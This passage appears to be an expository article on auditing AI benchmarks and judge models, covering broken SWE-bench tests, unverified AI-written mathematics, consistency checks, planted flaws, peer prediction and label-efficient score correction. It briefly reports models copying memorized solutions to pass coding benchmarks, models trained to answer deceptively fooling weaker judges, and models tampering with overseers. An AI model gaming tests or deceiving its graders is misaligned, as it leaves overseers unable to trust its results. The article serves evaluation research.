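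Tests of computer programs have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and the change must pass tests the model can't see. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

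In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that fixed every bug as described might score only about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. On one problem, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2 had memorized it from the software's release notes. The tests therefore rejected some correct repairs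 and passed some that relied on memorized details.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the audit was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but likely to miss tests that accept faulty work, which models would usually pass. The 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark, since the engineers didn't examine the other 362 problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it. In the audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, automated screening flagged 286 of 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents examined these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, working in groups of five, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

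This audit did look for lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that rate must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

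OpenAI benefits if people blame the test when its models fail, but an independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, also estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. People found these faults because they could inspect the tests and the models' attempts, much as Krumdick and colleagues found wrong reference answers in MT-Bench by working through them.

### Experts grading new research

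New research has no answer key, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked researchers to grade an AI agent's attempts at questions those researchers had spent months on. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, received the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

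Model reviewers were milder. The agent's own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", and an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. The models noticed many of the same faults as the authors, including hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor complaints. A grader can evidently find the right faults and still misjudge how serious they are. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right too, and we can't tell from this study whether the model reviewers would have recognised a good paper.

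The human reviewers weren't neutral either. They knew an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approach to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed these possible biases and released the reviews so others can check them.

They chose this method because ordinary peer review is a weak test of AI research. A conference reviewer may have only a few hours and may not know the topic well. A developer can also submit many generated papers and announce only the accepted ones, so a single acceptance is little evidence of how good the system usually is.

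### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians had a much larger grading job in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts, which fall into 372 groups of related results, contain claimed full or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

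OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems.

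These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody had checked most of the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

Experts struggle even to follow some manuscripts. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, reports that a senior colleague found one on a favourite problem of his so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, called one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". That verdict is weak evidence against the result, since judge models often reject correct answers they can't confirm.

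How OpenAI selected the results also matters. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In a hypothetical case where the model solved 300 of them and a checker accepted all 300 correct solutions and 2% of the 3,700 wrong ones, about 20% of the accepted solutions would be wrong. The Lean proofs protect some of the published results from this problem, but for the rest it would help to know how many attempts failed and how OpenAI checked them. Sutherland has called on the company to publish the problems its model couldn't solve.

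A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, in which case the computer checked only one of them.

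Checking a proof also doesn't show that the result is new. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

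Expert checking is hard to speed up. For First Proof, a test of AI systems on research-level problems, mathematicians graded proofs in two days, although reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that they accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, and that some borderline cases left the final scores uncertain. OpenAI later produced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory and gave it to five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it.

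### A judge model beside business experts

For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. Six models answered the questions, and two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored five qualities, including reasoning and clarity, from 1 to 5 and marked which checklist points the answer covered. The judge model DeepSeek v4-Pro then graded the same answers in the same way.

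| Model | Quality score from experts | Quality score from judge | Checklist score from experts | Checklist score from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

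The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts on both quality and checklist scores. It gave the three best models higher quality scores than the experts did and the three weakest models lower ones, but its checklist scores were lower than the experts' for all six. Whether it scored the best models above or below the experts therefore depended on the type of grading.

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the judge exaggerates the differences between models. The experts may also understate them. Two experts grading the same answer agreed only weakly on its quality, with a correlation of 0.29. If some of their scores were close to random, those scores would have pulled every model's average towards the middle.

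The judge's rankings agreed more closely with individual experts' rankings than the experts' rankings did with each other. On quality, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.48 between the judge and an expert, and 0.35 between two experts. Arnal and colleagues think this is because the judge's scores vary more, but Kendall's tau depends only on order, so stretching the scores wouldn't change it. The judge may have been more consistent than a single expert. Or it may have recognised the stronger models' style and ranked the models in much the same order on every question, as Stephan and colleagues' judges seem to have done with maths solutions.

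Experts also answered 33 of the questions, and their answers met 94.9% of the checklist points, far more than any model's. However, each expert had written the checklist for the question they answered, and the experts had revised the questions or checklists until an earlier model met no more than 60% of the points. The comparison therefore probably overstates the experts' advantage, even though the graders didn't know who had written the answers.

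### Judge models as a measure of AI progress

People also use judge models' verdicts to support claims about how fast AI is improving. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended programming sessions as evidence that AI is improving itself, and that a language model judged which sessions succeeded.

If a judge does better than chance and its error rates stay the same, the success rate it reports can rise only if the model succeeds more often. If failures become harder to recognise, however, the judge may accept more of them, and the reported rate can rise without any improvement in the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always succeeds in half its sessions and the judge accepts 90% of the successes. If the share of failures it accepts grows from 20% to 40%, the reported success rate rises from 55% to 65%. People could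 test for this by rating a sample of sessions from before and after the rise without seeing the judge's verdicts.

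## Finding a grader's errors without an answer key

If a company uses a judge model to grade research reports that none of its staff can assess, it can check the judge by looking for verdicts that can't all be true, or by inserting a flaw into a report and seeing whether the judge detects it. It can't count the judge's mistakes, because nobody knows which reports are right.

### Verdicts that contradict each other

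If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, you can tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing anything about football. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. An auditor picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, asks the system each one separately, and looks for answers that violate that relation. Each violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

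They tried the test on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person and scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, provided neither side can castle. Across 200,000 such positions, Leela's score changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but lowered the chance to 0% after Black made that move. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

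GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. In a test of bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse. Both models are long out of date, but this kind of test works on any model.

It also works on a grader. The auditor can reword an answer without changing its content, or swap the order of two answers in a comparison, and have the grader judge again. Suppose a grader marks 200 answers right or wrong, then marks reworded versions of them and changes its verdict on 40. Exactly one verdict in each of those 40 pairs is wrong, so at least 40 of the 400 verdicts, or 10%, are wrong. But the grader could be wrong both times on any of the other 160 answers, so its error rate could be as high as 90%.

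Mutually exclusive answers provide more information about a grader's leniency. If a question has one correct number and the grader accepts three different numbers from different producers, it has wrongly accepted at least two.

How many errors an auditor finds can depend on which part of the input they reword. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicted human-rights violations from the facts of court cases. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it gave the most attention reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

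Passing one check doesn't mean a system will pass others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of large violations on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A grader can also pass the rewording test perfectly and still be wrong, if it accepts everything or applies the same wrong rule every time.

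### Planted flaws

An auditor who plants a flaw in a piece of work knows where at least one mistake is, even without an answer key. The auditor takes strong work, makes copies with a known flaw, and gives the grader a mixture of originals and flawed copies. Rejecting 90% of the flawed copies is good evidence that the grader notices the flaw if it rejects only 10% of the originals, but not if it rejects 88% of them. The rejection rate for originals isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many of them are correct, but the difference between the two rates shows how much the flaw affects the verdict.

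Software testers use the same idea, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted flaws, along with 8 genuine ones that other people confirm, he has apparently found about 80% of the genuine flaws too, which leaves about 2 undiscovered. This assumes that genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If he actually finds only 40% of the genuine ones, there were 20 and 12 remain.

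Genuine flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. An auditor can only plant mistakes that he understands, and a strong producer may make mistakes that he doesn't. The producer may also have corrected the errors it could notice, leaving the ones it couldn't. A planted flaw usually changes one step and so clashes with the rest, but when a producer makes a genuine mistake, it builds the later steps on that mistake, so they are consistent with it.

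*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 paper, shows that real errors can fit in well with the text around them. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors that people had marked in AI-written answers, without seeing the documents the answers drew on, and found 64.8% of them. When the researchers added a check for contradictions within each answer, it found only 29.9%, because the answers contradicted their sources but not themselves. These figures are rough. A cruder count, which credited Gemini for quoting the faulty passage, put the first at 95%.

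An auditor learns more about a grader when it misses an obvious flaw than when it catches one, because a grader that misses obvious flaws will probably miss subtler ones too. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five judge models graded 1,200 answers from small models that coach dental hygiene students. By accident, 35 answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of these ended in repeated, irrelevant or invented text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave them an average of 0.44 out of 1 for relevance, compared with 0.98 for other answers from the same models. Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98, compared with 0.99. The advice before the nonsense may have been sound, so a judge could fairly leave the correctness score unchanged, but doing the same for relevance is hard to defend.

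### Changing what the grader sees

A grader may miss an error because it wasn't shown the evidence. In one case from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The AI assistant retrieved a passage that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, then answered that it couldn't determine the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the mistake when it also saw the passage.

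An auditor can test for this by having the grader judge the same work with and without its source material and counting the verdicts that change. The paper did so with three judges on 1,100 human-labelled claims. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, where guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest of the three, couldn't make up for the missing document.

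Giving a grader a document can change its verdicts without making them more accurate. Gemini found more of the marked errors when given a document belonging to a different question (76.1%, up from 60.7%), but its false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An auditor should therefore also test the grader with an irrelevant document. If that changes as many verdicts as the real one, the grader is probably reacting to the presence of a document rather than to its content.

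If a program can check the result, the auditor can also have the producer act on the grader's complaints. On one set of tasks, the producers' answers initially met 84% of the stated requirements. That share fell to 70% after they revised their work to satisfy a judge that hadn't seen the task. When the researchers instead told them only to revise, it rose to 87%.

The paper comes from a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the thresholds they had set beforehand. The comparison with and without documents is more reliable because it uses published human labels. But supplying a document helps only if the grader can use it. When the grader judged summaries of long documents, supplying the document raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

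### Extending a trend from checkable work

An auditor can usually check some of the work, such as maths problems with known answers, and use the grader's accuracy on that part to predict its accuracy on the rest. A single average over the checked work is a poor predictor because the unchecked work tends to be harder.

Suppose a grader catches 80% of mistakes on questions it can answer itself and 40% on questions it can't. If it can answer three-quarters of the checkable questions, and mistakes are equally common on both kinds, its true negative rate on the checkable questions is 70%. If it can answer only a fifth of the uncheckable questions, the same two rates predict a true negative rate of 48% on those. The auditor has to estimate that share, because nobody can check the grader's own answers to those questions either. Repeated tries offer one clue, since a grader that gives a different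 answer each time probably can't answer the question correctly.

Even 48% may be too high if the work that can't be checked comes from stronger producers. Singh and colleagues' judges did worse on strong producers' answers than on weak producers', but two groups of producers are too few to show the shape of a trend. With several groups, an auditor can use the grader's accuracy on weaker producers to predict its accuracy on the strongest producers whose work she can still check, then compare the prediction with the measured accuracy. If the two are close, it is reasonable to extend the trend by one more step of about the same size, but the test doesn't support a much larger step.

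There is also evidence that judges can fail badly when the gap between them and the answering model is wide. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, told some models to answer deceptively and others honestly. Judge models did worse than random guessing at telling the two apart when the answering model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. This failure could not be predicted from a trend measured only on honest models. Testing on maths problems with short answers also can't reveal a mistake that occurs only in research plans.

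### Rewarding a report that predicts another

Peer prediction needs no checkable work, at least in theory. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way of paying people for honest reports that nobody can verify. A grader earns more when her report helps to predict what another grader will report. One version of the rule is

score = ln P(other's report, given yours) − ln P(other's report)

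Suppose Ann and Ben grade proofs, half of which are sound. Each judges 80% of them correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), so they agree on 68% of proofs. Without knowing Ann's report, we would put the chance that Ben calls a proof sound at 50%. A match therefore adds ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, to Ann's score, and a mismatch subtracts 0.45. The table shows her average score if Ben is honest.

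| What Ann reports | How often she matches Ben | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always "sound" | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of what she believes | 32% | −0.21 |

Honesty is Ann's best choice as long as Ben is honest too. But if both always say "sound", they match every time and earn 0.31 each. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that honest reporting is only one of many stable arrangements under the original method, and that uninformative ones can earn rewards at least as high. A scorer who noticed this could raise its estimate of the chance that Ben says "sound" to 100%, which would reduce the reward to zero.

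Qiu and colleagues applied the rule to language models' answers instead of graders' verdicts. A separate model, which they call the expert although it can be very small, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. They prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The result holds approximately without shared beliefs if the group of models is large and varied.

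In their main training experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

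Surprisingly, small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues correlated scores with whether answers were correct, for producers of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of the expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Asking a judge model | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

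Their explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it depends on what it reads, and an honest answer helps it much more than a deceptive one. A strong expert needs less help, which may explain why the correlation shrinks, but not why it turns negative.

The correlations look small partly because each answer is either right or wrong. When the researchers averaged scores by subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Someone without an answer key couldn't tell when the scores favoured wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some checkable work.

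The scoring method can also fail when too many models give deceptive answers. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four copies were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three copies were deceptive. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) studies a related threat, in which the models being scored try to tamper with the overseer.

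### Comparing judges with one another

DeShong and colleagues' paper, also from October 2026, proposes a simpler procedure for deciding which judges deserve an expert's time. Before any expert grading, a developer looks for missing or constant scores, compares the candidate judges with established ones, and tests whether any judge favours its own model family. The developer then checks whether the choice between two producers depends on which judge is used.

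The first step takes little effort and catches real problems. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every answer full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets of answers. The comparison included two judges small enough to run on a university's own computers, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. On six of seven qualities, their rankings agreed with those of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol about as closely as those two commercial judges agreed with each other. But the commercial judges' rankings had a correlation of only 0.34 on safety and 0.58 on correctness, so that level of agreement was easy to match.

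The judges disagreed most about invented claims. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of 400 answers for them, 39 of which no other judge flagged. It may have caught real inventions that the others missed, or it may have been oversensitive. No expert has graded the answers, so DeShong and colleagues can't tell which, and they plan to include these flags in the expert review. It would make sense to also include a random sample of the answers on which all the judges agreed, because the judges may share an error.

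### When every grader makes the same mistake

If every available grader believes that last year's tax rate still applies, they will all accept returns that use it, and comparing their grades won't reveal the error. If one grader did know the new rate, peer prediction would penalise that grader, unless they had also learned that the others were out of date.

Rewording the returns wouldn't help either, since the graders would apply the old rate each time. Asking a linked question, such as what the current rate is, might help. If the graders give the new rate but accept returns that use the old one, the auditor has caught a contradiction.

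If every grader of tax returns believes an old tax rate still applies, an auditor who knows the new rate can expose the mistake by putting the old rate in a correct return and checking whether any grader flags it. An auditor who shares the graders' belief wouldn't think to try this. Comparing the graders' judgments with returns the tax office has already assessed would also expose the mistake, as long as some of those returns are from this year. So would giving the graders the current tax table, even if nobody suspected the rate was wrong, provided they used it.

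These audits work because the auditor, the tax office or the table supplies knowledge that the graders lack. When nobody has that knowledge, errors can be found only through contradictions. Before Heawood drew the map that contradicted Kempe's proof, no one knew Kempe had made a mistake, so no one could have planted it in another proof to test reviewers.

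## Correcting scores with a few trusted labels

Suppose a developer has a judge model's verdicts on 10,000 outputs and can pay experts for gold labels on 300 of them. Those labels alone give a rough estimate of the producer's true score. They also show how the judge errs, so the developer can combine them with the verdicts to get a better estimate. The improvement is usually modest when the producer is more capable than the judge.

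### Undoing the judge's error rates

A judge reports a score of bp + (1 − b)(1 − q), so anyone who knows its true positive rate p and its true negative rate q can solve for the true score b:

true score = (reported score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues propose using it for judge models.

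Suppose the developer measured p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 on a weaker producer's work and uses those figures to correct every later score.

| Case | True score | Judge's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker producer | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Stronger producer, same error rates | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Stronger producer, subtler errors (q is really 0.3) | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| Stronger producer, unfamiliar methods (p is really 0.7) | 80% | 64% | 48% |

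The correction is exact when the judge's error rates stay the same. When the judge catches only 30% of the stronger producer's mistakes, the reported score is 86% and the corrected score is 92%, which is twice as far from the true score as the reported one. The correction also doubles the error for the producer with unfamiliar methods, because the formula divides by p + q − 1, which is 0.5 here. For a more lenient judge with p = 0.96 and q = 0.25, the formula would divide by 0.21 and magnify an unexpected change in the reported score almost fivefold.

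Calibration on weaker work doesn't safely transfer to stronger work. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss a larger share of stronger producers' mistakes, which suggests that calibration figures from weaker work tend to make strong producers look too good. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents. It recommends correcting a score only if the calibration data cover the agent being graded, and otherwise reporting a range of possible scores.

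*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that two judges' error rates varied substantially across several pairs of models. Without correction, the confidence intervals for some comparisons never contained the true value. Methods that used gold labels from the same comparison produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should. However, those intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide, which is too wide to separate leading models.

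Fresh labels are also an inefficient way to measure q for a strong producer. If the producer is right 80% of the time, 100 gold labels will include only about 20 mistakes. An estimate of q from 20 mistakes has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating p and q separately. It measures the judge's overall bias on a small labelled sample and subtracts it:

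estimate = judge's average score on the unlabelled outputs − (judge's average − gold average on the labelled outputs)

For example, suppose the judge accepts 86% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. On 300 labelled outputs from the same producer, it accepts 87% and the experts accept 80%. The judge's acceptance rate seems to be 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 79%.

This estimate is right on average whatever p and q are, because the judge's bias is measured on work from the producer being graded. It requires a random sample and trustworthy experts. If the experts miss the same subtle flaws as the judge, the PPI estimate will contain the same error.

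PPI can still be imprecise. With p = 0.9, q = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the differences between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels have the same variance as the gold labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the simple version of PPI would therefore be no more precise than averaging the 300 gold labels alone.

The remedy is to take a weighted average of the PPI estimate and the plain gold average, choosing the weight that minimises the variance. With unlimited judge verdicts, the variance is then

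variance = (1 − ρ²) × b(1 − b) / n

where n is the number of gold labels and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. The judge's verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the gold labels, so the experts' labels only have to average out the rest. A plain average of n labels has a variance of b(1 − b)/n, so with PPI the labels count as 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many.

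Dorner and colleagues give a formula for the correlation, in which a is the score the judge reports:

ρ² = b / (1 − b) × (p − a)² / (a(1 − a))

In the example, a is 0.8, so ρ² = 4 × 0.01/0.16 = 0.25 and ρ is 0.5. The 300 labels give the precision of 400, and the margin of error shrinks from about 4.5 points to 3.9. If q is 0.3 instead, they give the precision of only 317.

### How much a weaker judge can save

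Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge that grades against its own answers can reverse a ranking. They also tested the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which GPT-4 answered 84% of questions correctly. They created imaginary models by changing some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to right ones, and grading these models against GPT-4's answers badly distorted their ranking. Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, also badly distorted the ranking of ten real models.

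In another test, a simulated judge was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random. It still ranked the models almost perfectly, because random mistakes, unlike shared ones, affect all models similarly.

High agreement doesn't make a judge useful for PPI either. If a producer is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts a random 95% of its answers has high agreement with the gold labels and no bias on average. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with those labels, so they don't reduce the number of gold labels needed.

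In their main theorem, Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 when a judge's agreement with the gold labels is at least 50% but no higher than the producer's true score. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

When the judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing responses with its own answers, its agreement equals its accuracy, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the producer. On other tasks, agreement is a fair measure of the judge's ability only if judging is about as hard as doing the task.

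To prove the limit, Dorner and colleagues hold b and the agreement rate fixed and find the value of q that makes ρ² largest. That value is always 0 or 1. If q is 0, ρ² is at most 1/9. If q is 1, the judge catches every mistake, and ρ² is largest when the agreement rate is b, the highest the condition allows. ρ² is then 1 − 1/(2b), which is at most 1/2 because b is at most 1.

For example, suppose a producer gets 98 of 100 answers right, and 98 of the judge's verdicts are also right. At best, the judge rejects both wrong answers and mistakenly rejects two right ones, so half of the answers it rejects are right. Even in this best case, 300 trusted labels combined with the judge's verdicts give only as much precision as 588 trusted labels alone.

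They also prove that no other method can beat optimally weighted PPI when scores are pass or fail and the labelled outputs are a random sample. The proof covers only methods whose estimates are right on average and that use nothing about the outputs except the judge's verdicts and the gold labels.

The limit can be well below a factor of two. On yes-or-no questions where the producer is right wherever the judge is right, the judge can make the labels count as at most 1.125 times as many. For any judge that does better than chance, ρ² can't exceed the smaller of p and q, so a judge that catches 30% of a producer's mistakes can make the labels count as at most 1.43 times as many.

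Dorner and colleagues calculated, for real models, the factor by which a judge could at most multiply the effective number of trusted labels. On MMLU, the factor never exceeded two, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often far below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it graded. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but stayed below it. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

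Llama 3.1 405B consistently saved more labels when it graded MMLU answers by the probability it gave them instead of by verdict, but the effective number of labels still increased less than twofold for the stronger Claude 3.5. The researchers also calculated the savings separately for each of the 57 subjects, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some of them. With GPT-4 judging two stronger models, the effective number of labels increased less than twofold in every subject.

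A judge can save more labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the producer. If it makes half as many, it could at best make the trusted labels as useful as four times as many would be without it. A judge could make fewer mistakes than a strong producer if checking the work is much easier than doing it, or if someone has enough labelled data to train a specialised judge.

### Using limits on the error rates

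PPI saves so little because the developer has to measure the judge's bias again for each producer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that much larger savings would be possible if p and q were known exactly. Each judge verdict would then count as ρ² of a gold label, with no upper limit on the total. With ρ² at 0.25, 10,000 verdicts would add the equivalent of 2,500 labels to the original 300.

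Nobody knows the exact rates for a new producer, but a developer may be able to set limits on them. Suppose she knows that p is 0.9 and believes that q is between 0.3 and 0.6. If the judge reports 86%, the correction formula puts the true score between 80% and 92%. This range is valid only if the limits are right. If q is actually 0.2, the true score is 60%.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses such limits in statistical tests of whether a model meets a standard. Correct limits make the tests more powerful while controlling the rate of false alarms. If the judge is worse than the limits allow, the tests can raise too many false alarms.

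Shen and colleagues estimate the true score, p and q by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. They use the labelled outputs to calculate a range that contains each rate with 75% probability, and consider only values of p and q within those ranges. If the judge catches 12 of 20 labelled mistakes, for example, the range for q is roughly 0.47 to 0.71. The range narrows with more labels.

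Limiting the rates makes the estimate less variable but can bias it. Shen and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which the developer fixes p and q at slightly wrong values. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, so with enough data a method without limits does better. When most outputs are correct, an error in p matters more than an equal error in q, and nine times as much if the producer is right 90% of the time.

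In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike, about as much as 10% more gold labels would. A version that sets separate limits according to the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't strictly apply to this method, because the method allows a small bias. But the two main experiments don't test how well it works when the producer is stronger than the judge. Llama 3.1 8B judged a model with half a billion parameters in one, and Llama 3.3 70B judged the older Alpaca 7B in the other.

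### Giving a few judges a veto

A developer can also combine several judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and then had each model judge all of it. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

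A majority vote hardly helps when most judges are too lenient, and it caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore counted feedback as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error among the six models' scores fell from 4.8 points to 2.8.

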